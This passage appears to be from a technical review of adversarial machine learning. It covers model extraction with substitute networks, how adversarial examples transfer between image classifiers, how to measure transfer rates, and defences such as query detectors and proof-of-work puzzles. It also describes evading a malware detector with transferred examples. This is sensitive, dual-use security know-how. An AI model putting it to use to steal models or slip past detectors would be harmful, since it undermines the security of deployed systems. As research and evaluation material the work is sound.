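On MNIST, fidelity rose by two points while targeted success rose fourfold. Steps towards random classes spread the queries over the boundaries with all the other classes, and a targeted search depends on where those boundaries are. Fidelity on test images does not reflect this difference. A fourth method, which took small steps within a tight budget, reached 87.0% fidelity on MNIST but only 12.0% untargeted success, less than half that of the colour shift. Fidelity is also a poor guide across datasets, since the Fashion-MNIST substitutes were less faithful than the MNIST ones but their examples fooled the target more often.

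On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian method achieved lower fidelity than random colour shifts and targeted success no better than chance, even though the substitute had the same architecture as the target.

### Correlated gradient signs

In an appendix, Papernot and colleagues suggest why examples made on an imperfect substitute transfer. FGSM would produce the same example from two models whose gradients have the same signs at an image. For each pixel, they counted how often the sign was positive in the substitute, in the target, and in both. If the signs were independent, the frequency for both would equal the product of the separate frequencies. A chi-squared statistic, which sums the departures from independence over all pixels, was between 61,403 and 88,813 for their substitutes and 596 for random signs. The signs matched most often at the centre of the image, where the digits are, and more often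 in later rounds of training.

This rules out independence but does not measure how strong the relationship is. The substitute with the same architecture as the target had the lowest score, 61,403, and its examples transferred best.

Even a modest correlation would help. Suppose a linear target has n weights of equal size, and the substitute gets the sign right for a share a of them. Its FGSM step then changes the target's score 2a − 1 times as much as a step with every sign right. With 60% of the signs right, this is a fifth of the full effect. Random signs typically produce 1/√n of the full effect, or 1/28 on MNIST, so the substitute's step is 5.6 times as effective as noise of the same size.

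### Larger images and better starting points

The weak results on CIFAR-10 depend on which images are used as queries as well as how many. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, compared Jacobian-based augmentation from 150 seed images with the same number of queries on real images of the kind the target was trained to classify. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, 24,000 queries gave a fidelity of 26.6% with augmentation and 95.3% with real images. On CIFAR-10, 9,000 queries gave 31.1% with augmentation and 66.0% with real images. The augmented images are all small variations on the same 150 photographs, so they do not capture how other cats or lorries look.

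Later methods therefore use other sources of information about natural images, such as unlabelled data. Jagielski and colleagues queried a CIFAR-10 target on only 250 images but also trained the substitute on the rest of the training set without labels, which raised fidelity from 53.61% to 88.79%. The same method reached 96.38% fidelity on SVHN. The method requires a large collection of images from the target's domain, which a tester may not have.

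A pretrained model can supply similar knowledge. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) started from a large vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images and trained only its final layer on a target's labels for 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The copy agreed with the target on 94.28% of CIFAR-10 test images when the target was built from the same pretrained transformer, but on only 73.20% when the target was built from ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network.

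Raj and Varma conclude that models built on large pretrained networks are easier to steal. But the ResNet-18 target was only 80.74% accurate, compared with 97.61% for the transformer, and a copy cannot easily predict so many errors. When they retrained all of ResNet-18's layers, its accuracy rose to 96.54% and the copy's accuracy rose from 82.97% to 92.17%, so much of the original gap was probably due to the target's low accuracy. Copies still agreed more with transformers after this change. On Indoor-67 and Caltech-256, which have more classes, agreement with the large transformer was only 60.52% and 62.94%.

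*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports that a pretrained substitute does well even against a target trained from scratch. But a substitute trained from scratch copies a pretrained target less faithfully than it copies a target trained from scratch.

### Substitutes without real data

Data-free methods replace the seed images with a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. The tester trains the generator to produce images on which the substitute and the target disagree, and trains the substitute to agree with the target on them. Improving the generator requires the target's gradient, which the tester must estimate with extra queries. In Dziedzic and colleagues' tests, one such method with access to logits reached 97.2% fidelity on SVHN after 2 million queries and 88.0% on CIFAR-10 after 20 million. The generator's images also keep changing during training, which makes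 the substitute's accuracy unstable. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) addresses this problem.

Generator methods use many of their queries at the start, when the untrained generator produces only noise. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, avoid this by using Stable Diffusion, an image generator that is already trained, and searching its internal space for images about which the target is uncertain. With 2,000 queries they reached 52.1% agreement on SVHN, more than 16 points above earlier generator methods. The copy is still poor, with far lower agreement than Jagielski and colleagues achieved using 250 queries and unlabelled real images. Thesia and Suthar describe their setting as label-only, but the uncertainty measure that guides their search requires the target's probabilities.

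Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, prompt a diffusion model with class names to generate 200,000 images. They pretrain the substitute on these images, with the class names as labels, before querying the target. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 150,000 label-only queries, PGD examples from their substitute fooled the target 66.78% of the time. In the same comparison, the rate was 49.44% for the best earlier data-free method and 7.79% for Papernot and colleagues' method.

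This substitute classified 80.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly before any queries to the target and about 81.5% after 5,000, so little of its accuracy came from the target. Transfer may therefore depend less here on imitating the target than on a resemblance between any two classifiers that have learned the same classes. During pretraining, the success rate of transferred attacks peaked within the first five passes through the data, then declined while accuracy kept rising.

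Most of this work concerns images, but *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes data-free extraction of recommender systems and of models that process text.

### A substitute for one image

A tester who wants an adversarial example for one image can use a substitute that matches the target only near that image. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, train a small network on the target's labels for the image and 299 similar ones. They search for an adversarial example on this substitute and try it on the target. If it fails, they add the failed example to the training set with the target's label, shrink the search region around it, and start again.

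On 100 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-50 target that returned only labels, this method found an adversarial example for every image, using about 488 queries per image. The average ℓ∞ change was 0.153, compared with 0.361 for HopSkipJump and 0.180 for the best of the other label-only methods at a similar number of queries. On CIFAR-10, the average change was 0.061 with 291 queries. Both averages are well above the usual limit of 8/255, or 0.031. The ImageNet average also exceeds 0.125, the initial search radius that Chistyakova and Pautov give, so the 100% success rate must include changes larger than that radius.

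The method also provably succeeds within a fixed number of rounds. After each failure, the new substitute must give the failed example its original label by some minimum margin. If the substitute's scores can change only at a limited rate, its label cannot change within a certain distance of that point. The search region eventually shrinks below this distance, so it no longer contains any adversarial examples for the substitute.

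The proof assumes that the search on the substitute always finds an adversarial example, and it reaches a contradiction unless an earlier example fooled the target. But if the target is robust within the radius, no example can fool it, so the search must eventually fail. The guarantee therefore cannot establish in advance that a given target has an adversarial example nearby.

### Detecting and slowing extraction queries

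Hiding or distorting the target's probabilities does not stop methods that use only labels. Making the labels unreliable hinders these methods more, but repeated queries can restore their success. Moshruba and Parsa tested spiking neural networks that turned each input into random pulses and so could give different labels for the same image. On MNIST, this reduced targeted success with the Jacobian method from 11.4% to 1.9%. A tester who queried each image five times and kept the most common label reached 12.0%, within the original total of 102,400 queries. Fidelity on test images was still lower than for the ordinary network, at 90.2% compared with 96.1%.

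Another defence is to look for suspicious patterns in a user's queries. PRADA, a detector from 2019, checks whether the distances between queries follow a normal distribution, as its designers expect for ordinary users. Jacobian-based augmentation produces an unusual number of close pairs because it makes each new image by slightly changing an existing one. With λ = 0.1 on MNIST, the new image is at most 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 from its parent in ℓ2. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that PRADA fails against attacks that use only natural images, and Thesia and Suthar point out that it also fails against attacks that use images from a diffusion model.

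Thesia and Suthar propose watching the order of the queries instead. Their detector records how the target's internal representation moves from one query to the next, and flags a user whose successive moves point in similar directions, as they would during a search. They report that the detector cuts their own attack's success to 21.6%. They expect the cosine between an ordinary user's successive moves to be near 0, but it would be about −0.5 for independent queries, because each query ends one move and starts the next. This lower baseline makes a steady drift easier to notice, but a tester could disguise the drift by mixing in unrelated queries.

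Dziedzic and colleagues make queries require more computation instead of blocking them. Before the user can read an answer, their computer has to find a string whose hash begins with k zero bits. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, but the target model's owner can check the result by computing one hash. The owner sets k according to how much the user's queries have revealed so far. To estimate this, the owner trains up to 250 models on separate parts of the training data and counts a query as revealing more when these models disagree on it.

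The table shows the time needed to complete all the queries on three targets, before and after adding the puzzles.

| Queries | MNIST, 10,000 queries | SVHN, 24,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 9,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 74 s → 84 s | 833 s → 859 s | 148 s → 182 s |
| Jacobian-based augmentation | 74 s → 91 s | 833 s → 6,424 s | 148 s → 200 s |
| Unrelated natural images | 74 s → 21,283 s | 833 s → 33,413 s | 148 s → 23,921 s |

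The puzzles hardly slow Jacobian-based augmentation on MNIST or CIFAR-10, probably because its queries stay close to real images and the owner's models mostly give them the same labels. Semi-supervised extraction, which queries only real images of the kind the target is meant to classify, also takes little longer than ordinary use, and it produces much better copies. Even the largest computing requirement in the table is less than ten hours.

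Defences that keep a record for each user are also weaker when several users split the queries between them, as Papernot and colleagues noted in 2016. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats extraction through many accounts as the main current threat. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested charging for each query separately, whoever sends it, but did not test this.

Owners can also put a watermark in a model, a hidden pattern of answers that a copy is likely to reproduce. The owner needs access to the copy to check for the watermark, but a tester who uses a substitute only to make adversarial examples never has to release the substitute.

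## Measuring how often adversarial examples transfer

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples fooling the source model that also fool the target model, counting only inputs that both models classified correctly before they were perturbed. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls this ratio the fooling rate and describes it as the most popular measure of transfer. Many of the success rates quoted for substitute models are not strictly transfer rates.

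### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a source model and a target model both classify the same 900 of 1,000 images correctly. A search finds adversarial examples that fool the source for 810 of the 900, and 486 of those examples also fool the target. The transfer rate is 486/810, or 60%. As a share of all 900 images, it is 54%, which is 60% multiplied by the search's 90% success rate on the source.

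The transfer rate and the share of all images whose adversarial examples fool the target can move in opposite directions. A weaker search might fool the source on only 450 of the 900 images, with 315 of those examples also fooling the target. The transfer rate would rise to 70%, while the share of all images would fall to 35%. This can happen because a weak search succeeds mainly on images close to the source's boundary, and many of those may be close to the target's boundary too.

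Many papers report the target's error rate on every altered image instead. Suppose the target also misclassifies 18 of the 90 images on which the search failed, and 80 of the 100 images that at least one model got wrong at the start. Its error rate is then 584/1,000, or 58.4%. This is close to the transfer rate, but it includes errors that the search did not cause.

A raw transfer rate also depends on how hard the target is to fool. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides it by the success rate of an attack run directly on the target. In one test, where all the models were adversarially trained, PGD examples made on a Swin vision transformer at ε = 4/255 fooled a ResNet-50 on 7.0% of images and a ConvNeXt, another convolutional network, on 2.2%. Direct PGD fooled the same two targets on 32.2% and 14.2% of images, so the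 normalised rates are 22% and 15%. Much of the threefold difference in the raw rates came from the ConvNeXt's greater robustness.

### A random-noise control

A large change can cause errors simply by damaging the image. To measure this effect, the tester should add random noise of the same size to the same images and count the target's errors. For FGSM, the noise can add or subtract ε at random for each pixel, which matches the size of the change in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. PGD often leaves some pixels short of the limit, so the tester has to scale the noise down to the ℓ2 length of the PGD change.

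If noise fools the target on 45 of the 900 images, general damage to the images could account for about 5 of the 54 percentage points. If noise fools it on 400, the 54% is weak evidence of transfer. In the early MNIST result from Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial examples fooled the target far more often than noise did.

Adversarial changes often have more visible structure than pixel noise, and this structure may itself cause more errors. A stricter control adds to each image the change that the search found for a different image, which keeps the size and texture but not the fit to the image. This control may miss some real transfer, because certain changes fool a model on many images.

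### Budget, goal and direction

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tested seven search methods on ordinary classifiers. They generated adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on a ConvNeXt and two vision transformers, using 500 images that every model classified correctly. The table gives the average success rate on the three targets for PGD and for OPS, the best of the seven methods. OPS averages gradients over randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image.

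| Goal | Budget | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Untargeted | 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Targeted | 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Targeted | 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

OPS fooled the source model on at least 95% of images in all four settings, so a failed search does not explain its lower success on the targets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the usual protocol, untargeted search at 16/255, overstates transfer because it counts errors caused by distortion. They recommend 4/255 as the main test.

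The protocol is lenient, but these figures do not show how much of the 71.9% comes from distortion. A smaller budget also gives the search less room to reach the target's boundary, so the rate would fall even if every error came from a weakness the models share. PGD's 6.2% at the larger budget shows that a change of up to 16/255 does not always ruin an image. A noise control with the same texture as the OPS changes would help to separate the effect of distortion from that of shared weaknesses.

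Adversarial examples can also transfer more often from model A to model B than from B to A. In the same study, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 at 4/255 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, while the rate in the opposite direction was 5.6%. The adversarially trained network is harder to fool directly, but the normalised rates still differ, at about 1% and 6%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained network responds to fewer pixels, and that ordinary networks tend to respond to those pixels too. The low rates in both directions also show that a shared architecture is not enough for examples to transfer.

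### Transfer between kinds of learner

Other kinds of classifier share this weakness with neural networks. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) compared five kinds of classifier on MNIST: neural networks, logistic regression, linear support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples of each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the most common label among the training examples closest to it.

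They first measured transfer between models of the same kind. They trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images and tried each model's adversarial examples on the other four. With FGSM at ε = 0.3, more than 94% of examples transferred between logistic regressions, and at least 49% between neural networks. The other three kinds showed less transfer.

To measure transfer between different kinds of model, they trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training images and generated adversarial examples using FGSM with ε = 0.25 where it applied. They also tested a sixth target, an ensemble in which the five models voted. The resulting matrix has a row for each source and a column for each target.

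- The decision tree was the most vulnerable target, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on the source.
- The neural network was the most resistant, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%.
- Examples made on the logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42% of the time.
- The ensemble misclassified up to 44.14%, again for examples made on the logistic regression, so voting gave only partial protection.

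The ranges appear to include examples made on the target itself, so they are not purely transfer rates. The rows are also hard to compare. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow matched the average ℓ1 size of most of the changes at 11.5%, but they could not adjust the method for decision trees, which produced changes of only about 1%. Examples made on the tree could therefore transfer poorly because the changes are small, rather than because the tree's boundary is different. These are also small models that classify simple digits, so the result for the neural network should not be carried over to photographs.

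### How a long search overfits its source

A search can exploit details of the source's boundary that the target lacks, much as a model can overfit its training data. For example, suppose the source is the earlier parabola, f(x) = 4 − 5x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂², and the target is g(x) = 4 − 3x₁ − 3x₂. Both functions equal 4 at (0, 0), and their gradients there point in the same direction, but with ε = 1 the two searches end at different points.

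| Search | End point | Source f | Target g |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | (1, 1) | 4 | −2 |
| PGD, steps of 0.5 | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 |

The FGSM example fools the target g, but the transfer rate would exclude it because it does not fool the source f. PGD fools only f, by following a bend in f that g does not have.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the largest current comparison, also shows that taking more steps can fool the source model more often but other models less often. It reports tests of untargeted examples made from 1,000 ImageNet-style images at ε = 16/255, usually with a ResNet-50 as the source. Single-step FGSM fooled the source on 49.2% of images, and taking ten steps of 1.6/255 raised this to 99.6%. But the same change lowered the error rate on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, from 54.6% to 36.5%.

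### Methods that improve transfer

Momentum makes the search less sensitive to local bends. At each step, the method scales the new gradient to a fixed size, adds it to a running total and moves each pixel in the direction of the total's sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The constant μ sets how much of the old total to keep. If one pixel's scaled gradient is 5, −2, 4 and −3 over four steps, then without momentum the pixel moves up, down, up and down, and ends where it started. With μ = 1, the totals are 5, 3, 7 and 4, so the pixel moves up every time.

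Momentum also makes the change larger. With ten steps of 1.6/255, a pixel reaches the limit of 16/255 only if every step goes the same way. Some of the improvement from momentum may therefore come from the size of the change rather than a better direction. Comparing perturbations of equal ℓ2 length would test this.

Another approach varies the input. The diverse inputs method randomly resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size before computing each gradient. As the steps add up, this favors changes that work for many versions of the image over those that work for only one exact arrangement of pixels. Other methods shift the image, dim it, mix in part of another image, or shuffle and rotate blocks of it. Gu and colleagues report that a higher chance of resizing improves transfer considerably and lowers success on the source model only slightly.

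The search can also attack several source models at once by averaging their losses, logits or probabilities. Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced this approach in a 2016 study of ImageNet networks. A change that exploits a quirk of one source has little effect on the others, so averaging favours changes that work on all of them. Some newer methods look for a region where the loss stays high at neighbouring points, so that a small difference between the source's boundary and the target's is less likely to make the example fail.

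The table compares these methods in the tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues. Each figure is the percentage of altered images that the models misclassified, averaged over the models in that group.

| Search | ResNet-50 (source) | Three other convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 45.2 | 16.0 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 29.3 | 12.3 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 |
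| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 64.8 | 40.5 |
| Momentum and four source models | 99.4 | – | 54.4 |
| MEF, which seeks flat regions of high loss | 99.3 | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.7 | 94.8 |

The row with four sources has no figure for the other convolutional networks because those networks were also sources. In Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, the search also adjusts the source's weights and learns a good starting point. They report that adding this to existing methods raises success by an average of 26.2% over ten ImageNet targets.

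These are error rates rather than transfer rates, because the formula counts images that the target already misclassified before they were perturbed. This matters most for the benchmark's adversarially trained target. Its error rate stayed between 39.7% and 41.4% for all four single-source searches at the top of the table, so most of its errors were probably on images it already misclassified.

The benchmark's overall averages include the source model. They are 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for the ten-step search, a difference of 2.6 points. Without the source model, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%, and the difference grows to 7 points.

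The ranking changes when the search is targeted. OPS produced the chosen class on only 23.7% of images, averaged over the seven ordinary targets. L2T, which learns what combination of image transformations to use at each step, reached 77.6% with 300 steps. But L2T succeeded on only 0.2% of images against the adversarially trained target.

### One-step examples against a malware detector

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, reported that FGSM examples transferred better than PGD ones to a malware detector. The detector was a random forest, a set of 200 decision trees that vote, and its inputs were 30 measurements of each Windows program file. They generated the examples on a small neural network trained on the forest's labels. FGSM had a higher success rate at all eight perturbation budgets, with a best result of 52.9% compared with 45.2% for ten-step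 PGD. They attribute the difference to PGD overfitting the neural network.

The success rate here is also the target's total error rate, which was already 11.8% for the forest before any files were changed. This baseline affects both methods equally, but the methods differ in how much they change the files. PGD's changes were about 21% shorter in ℓ2 on average, because FGSM always moves every measurement by the full ε.

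The gap between PGD and FGSM narrows when their changes are nearly equal in length. When both have a budget of 0.10, PGD has a success rate of 36.2% and FGSM has 45.4%. FGSM with a budget of 0.075 makes changes about as long as those of PGD at 0.10, and its success rate is 38.9%. More of the gap remains at the largest budgets. PGD at 0.20 has a success rate of 45.2%, while FGSM at 0.15, with slightly shorter changes, has 52.9%.

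The evidence for overfitting is weaker than the evidence that FGSM did better. Alevcan and colleagues report each success rate divided by the rate on the source. These ratios imply that both methods fooled the source on about 66% of files at every budget, even though they describe the source's error rate as rising with the budget. If PGD had overfitted the source, it should have fooled the source more often than FGSM did.

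The structure of the target may also explain FGSM's success. A decision tree changes its output only when a measurement crosses one of its thresholds, and FGSM crosses more thresholds because it moves every measurement by the full amount. Testing random changes of the same size would show how much of FGSM's success comes from this alone. The study also altered the measurements rather than the files, so it did not establish that working malware could produce these inputs.

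### Slightly robust source models

The choice of source model can matter as much as the search method. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon used ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained with different ℓ2 budgets as sources. They made targeted examples from 1,000 ImageNet images at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, using 300 steps with momentum, varied inputs and a loss that raises the logit of the chosen class. The table gives the percentage of examples that each target model assigned to the chosen class. CLIP, the last target, learned to match images with captions rather than sort them into ImageNet classes.

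| Source's training budget (ℓ2) | VGG16 | Inception v3 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0 | 43.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 55.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

The best training budget was about 0.1 for convolutional targets and higher for transformers. A budget of 0.1 gives very little robustness. Changing every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image by 16/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 24, or 240 times that budget. Transfer to ordinary targets declined when the source was much more robust, but transfer to strongly robust targets kept improving over most of the range.

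Springer and colleagues propose that slightly robust networks rely on features that many other networks also use, whereas ordinary networks share fewer features with each other. With stronger adversarial training, the source network stops using fragile features that ordinary target networks still rely on, so adversarial examples made with it no longer alter those features.

To test this, they altered images so that the source's last internal layer responded as it did to an unrelated picture. They then measured how similarly the target's last internal layer responded to the altered image and the unrelated picture. For VGG16, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary source, 0.53 with a training budget of 0.1, and 0.33 again with a budget of 5. Similarity and targeted transfer rose and fell together. However, both tests used the same search on the same sources, so a source whose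 gradients are easier to follow could have improved both results without sharing more features with the target.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) extend the comparison to more architectures in a follow-up, *Defense That Attacks*. They adversarially trained 36 networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. For the transfer test, they used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They made untargeted examples at 16/255 with a momentum method that averages gradients over darker copies of the image. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on these examples, so a lower figure means more successful attacks.

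| Source | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained sources outperformed ordinary ones by about 6 points against ordinary targets and by 35 points against adversarially trained targets. Ordinary sources also worked well when the target had a closely related architecture, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201.

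Awad and colleagues conclude that widespread adversarial training could make models easier to attack with adversarial examples made on other models. The 13.16% figure overstates this danger for two reasons. Most of their large adversarially trained networks already misclassified about a third of unaltered images. The attack budget of 16/255 was also eight times the training budget. The targets had little robustness left at that size, since direct PGD at only 5/255 reduced all 36 networks to less than 13% accuracy.

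Wang, Zheng and colleagues found much less transfer between adversarially trained classifiers at 4/255. PGD examples fooled the other models on an average of 5.8% of images and OPS examples on 5.9%, so OPS lost almost all of the large advantage it had with an ordinary source.

### Transfer between defended systems

Wang, Zheng and colleagues found far higher transfer rates for purifiers, defences that clean up an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. They ran PGD through a fast purifier based on a diffusion model and tried the resulting examples on eight other purifiers. Even with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the examples fooled each of the eight on 58.0% to 96.2% of images.

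Every system in this test used the same ResNet-50 behind its purifier, so the rates measure how often a change survives a different purifier, not how often it fools a different classifier. Even with the same classifier, examples made through a simple blurring filter fooled the system using DiffPure, a stronger diffusion purifier, on only 7.4% of images.

This test is still relevant to the common defence of keeping the exact purifier secret or switching between several at random. An attacker who already has the classifier may need only one suitable purifier to get past the others. The results do not show that an attacker who lacks the classifier could do the same.

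### Judging a reported rate

A reader can check a published rate against the following points.

- The paper should give the search's success rate on the source, the transfer rate and the number of images. With 486 successes out of 810, sampling error alone is about 3.4 percentage points either way at 95% confidence.
- If the paper gives only the target's error rate, compare it with the target's error rate on the unaltered images. Check that any average leaves out the source.
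- Look for a noise control with the same size in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. For a targeted search, find out how often the target already assigns unaltered images to the chosen class.
- Treat an untargeted result at 16/255 as the easy case, and look for results at a smaller budget or with a chosen class.
- When comparing targets, divide each rate by the success rate of a direct search on that target. Before using transfer as a measure of how similar two models are, check both directions.
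- Check whether the source and target share any components or pretrained weights, and which version of the weights each one uses. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that newer releases of the standard ResNet weights are harder to fool.
- Compare methods at equal computing cost and against strong older methods. Many recent searches compute gradients for several copies of the image at every step, and Wang, Ge and colleagues found that some newer methods did worse than an older one under the same conditions.
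- The tester should save the examples as ordinary image files, with rounded pixel values, before trying them on the target.

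## Testing whether close boundaries and aligned gradients explain transfer

The simplest explanation of transfer is that the target's boundary lies close to the source's, so an adversarial example that goes far enough past the source's boundary also crosses the target's. Suppose the source is the linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and the target is g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1. The point (2, 1) is at an ℓ2 distance of 1.6 from the source's boundary and 1.8 from the target's. Moving it 1.7 straight towards both boundaries changes only the source's prediction, while moving it 1.9 changes both predictions.

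If close boundaries and aligned gradients explain transfer, examples that barely cross the source's boundary should rarely transfer. Szegedy and colleagues saw this on MNIST, where lengthening each change made it far more likely to fool a second network. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found the same on ImageNet in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They chose 100 photographs that five networks all classified correctly, and made untargeted examples on each network in turn, all of which fooled that network. When the changes had a root mean square of 1.2 to 1.6 grey levels, between 0% and 16% of the examples transferred, depending on the pair of networks, compared with between 61% and 95% at about 23 grey levels. But 23 levels is a large change, since the usual limit of 16/255 lets no pixel change by more than 16.

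### The distance between two models' boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the gap between boundaries directly. They moved away from each test image in a straight line, in three directions:

- towards the nearest test image of a different class
- towards an adversarial example made on the source
- towards a random input that the source puts in a different class.

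Along each line, they recorded the distance at which each model changed its label. The gap between the two boundaries is the difference between these distances.

They compared a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST, and repeated the test on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps labelled as malicious or harmless. For most pairs of models, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the source's boundary, in all three directions. When the logistic regression was the source, for example, its boundary was about 4 away in the direction of another class, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of it. But when the support vector machine was the source, the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger, probably because it was trained as a separate classifier for each digit.

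Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues then made the target an adversarially trained network. The source's boundary was 1.64 away on average in the adversarial direction, and adversarial training increased the distance between the source's and target's boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63. A change of about 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 was therefore enough to reach both boundaries, which was within the search's budget of 5. They conclude that this kind of defence hardly moves the boundary and mainly makes the gradients less useful for finding it.

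These are averages, so they don't show how many images had a gap too wide to cross. The budget is also large, since Goodfellow's comparison of MNIST digits showed that an ℓ2 change of length 5 can be more than enough to turn a 4 into a 9.

### Counting the directions that transfer

An image may have adversarial examples in many directions. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular changes each fooled the source model, and how many of those also fooled the target model.

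The method relies on a limit on how many mutually perpendicular directions can partly align with the gradient. If k such directions all have the same cosine c with the gradient, then kc² cannot exceed 1, so k is at most 1/c². Suppose the source model's boundary is flat and lies at distance 1 from the input, and the perturbation budget is 5. Each direction then needs a cosine of at least 1/5 to reach the boundary, which allows 25 directions. If the target model has a parallel boundary at distance 1.25, the cosine must be at least 1/4 to reach both, which allows 16. The number of shared directions falls quickly as the gap between the boundaries grows.

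"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" tested two fully connected MNIST networks, limiting the change to each image to a length of 5. It reports an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions per image that fooled the source network, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. Random changes of length 5 within the space spanned by these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. The adversarial examples therefore fill a broad region around the image, and much of that region is common to both networks.

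Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions. On average, 15.18 directions fooled the source and only 2.24 of them transferred, even though a single step along the gradient transferred 68% of the time. The corresponding test on DREBIN used separate groups of up to ten features. On average, 42 groups fooled the source, and 22 of them transferred.

### A change made without any model

If the data leads accurate models to have boundaries in similar positions, an attacker should be able to fool several of them without access to any. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tested this on 3s and 7s from MNIST. They averaged all the images of each digit, then moved every image along the difference between the two averages, towards the other digit, by an ℓ2 distance of 4. People could still read the altered digits easily.

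| Classifier | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

With two classes, guessing would give about 50% accuracy. On DREBIN, the same method changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average and reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

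To explain when this works, they write each classifier as w·φ(x) + b. Here φ turns the input into features, such as the outputs of a network's last hidden layer, and w contains the weights on those features. The change fools the classifier if two conditions hold. The weights must point at least partly along the difference between the class averages in feature space, and φ must turn the shift between averages in the input into a similar shift in feature space. If a is the average movement towards the other class's average, measured in units of half the distance between the averages, and s is the average sideways movement, their theorem requires

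a ≥ 1 + s(1 − Δ)/Δ

where Δ is the cosine between w and the difference in averages. All the classifiers except the convolutional network met this condition.

The theorem's condition is too weak. The proof assumes that weights with cosine Δ to one direction have a cosine of at most 1 − Δ with any perpendicular direction, but the correct limit is √(1 − Δ²). For Δ = 0.6, the limit is 0.8 instead of 0.4. The factor (1 − Δ)/Δ should therefore be √(1 − Δ²)/Δ. For the quadratic model, where Δ = 0.51, this raises the factor from 0.96 to 1.69. Linear models are unaffected because they have no sideways movement, but the claim that the condition covers the quadratic model and the fully connected network needs rechecking. The measured accuracies do not depend on the theorem.

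### Two fragile models with no shared adversarial examples

Two accurate models can both have nearby adversarial examples without sharing them, although these results might suggest otherwise. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues showed this with a dataset of 3s and 7s. They let pixels take negative values and changed two pixels in the centre of each image. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7.

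A linear model cannot use this pattern, because neither pixel alone indicates the digit. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly. Both models remained easy to fool, the linear one by an ordinary gradient step and the quadratic one by reversing the sign of the product. Neither change fooled the other model, so fooling both required combining the two changes. Without the added pattern, more than 60% of gradient-step examples had transferred between the two types of model.

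Transfer therefore requires the two models to depend on the input in similar ways, as well as to be accurate and fragile. The counterexample is artificial, though, and compares two very simple types of model, so it doesn't show how often networks trained on real photographs differ this much.

### Gradient alignment

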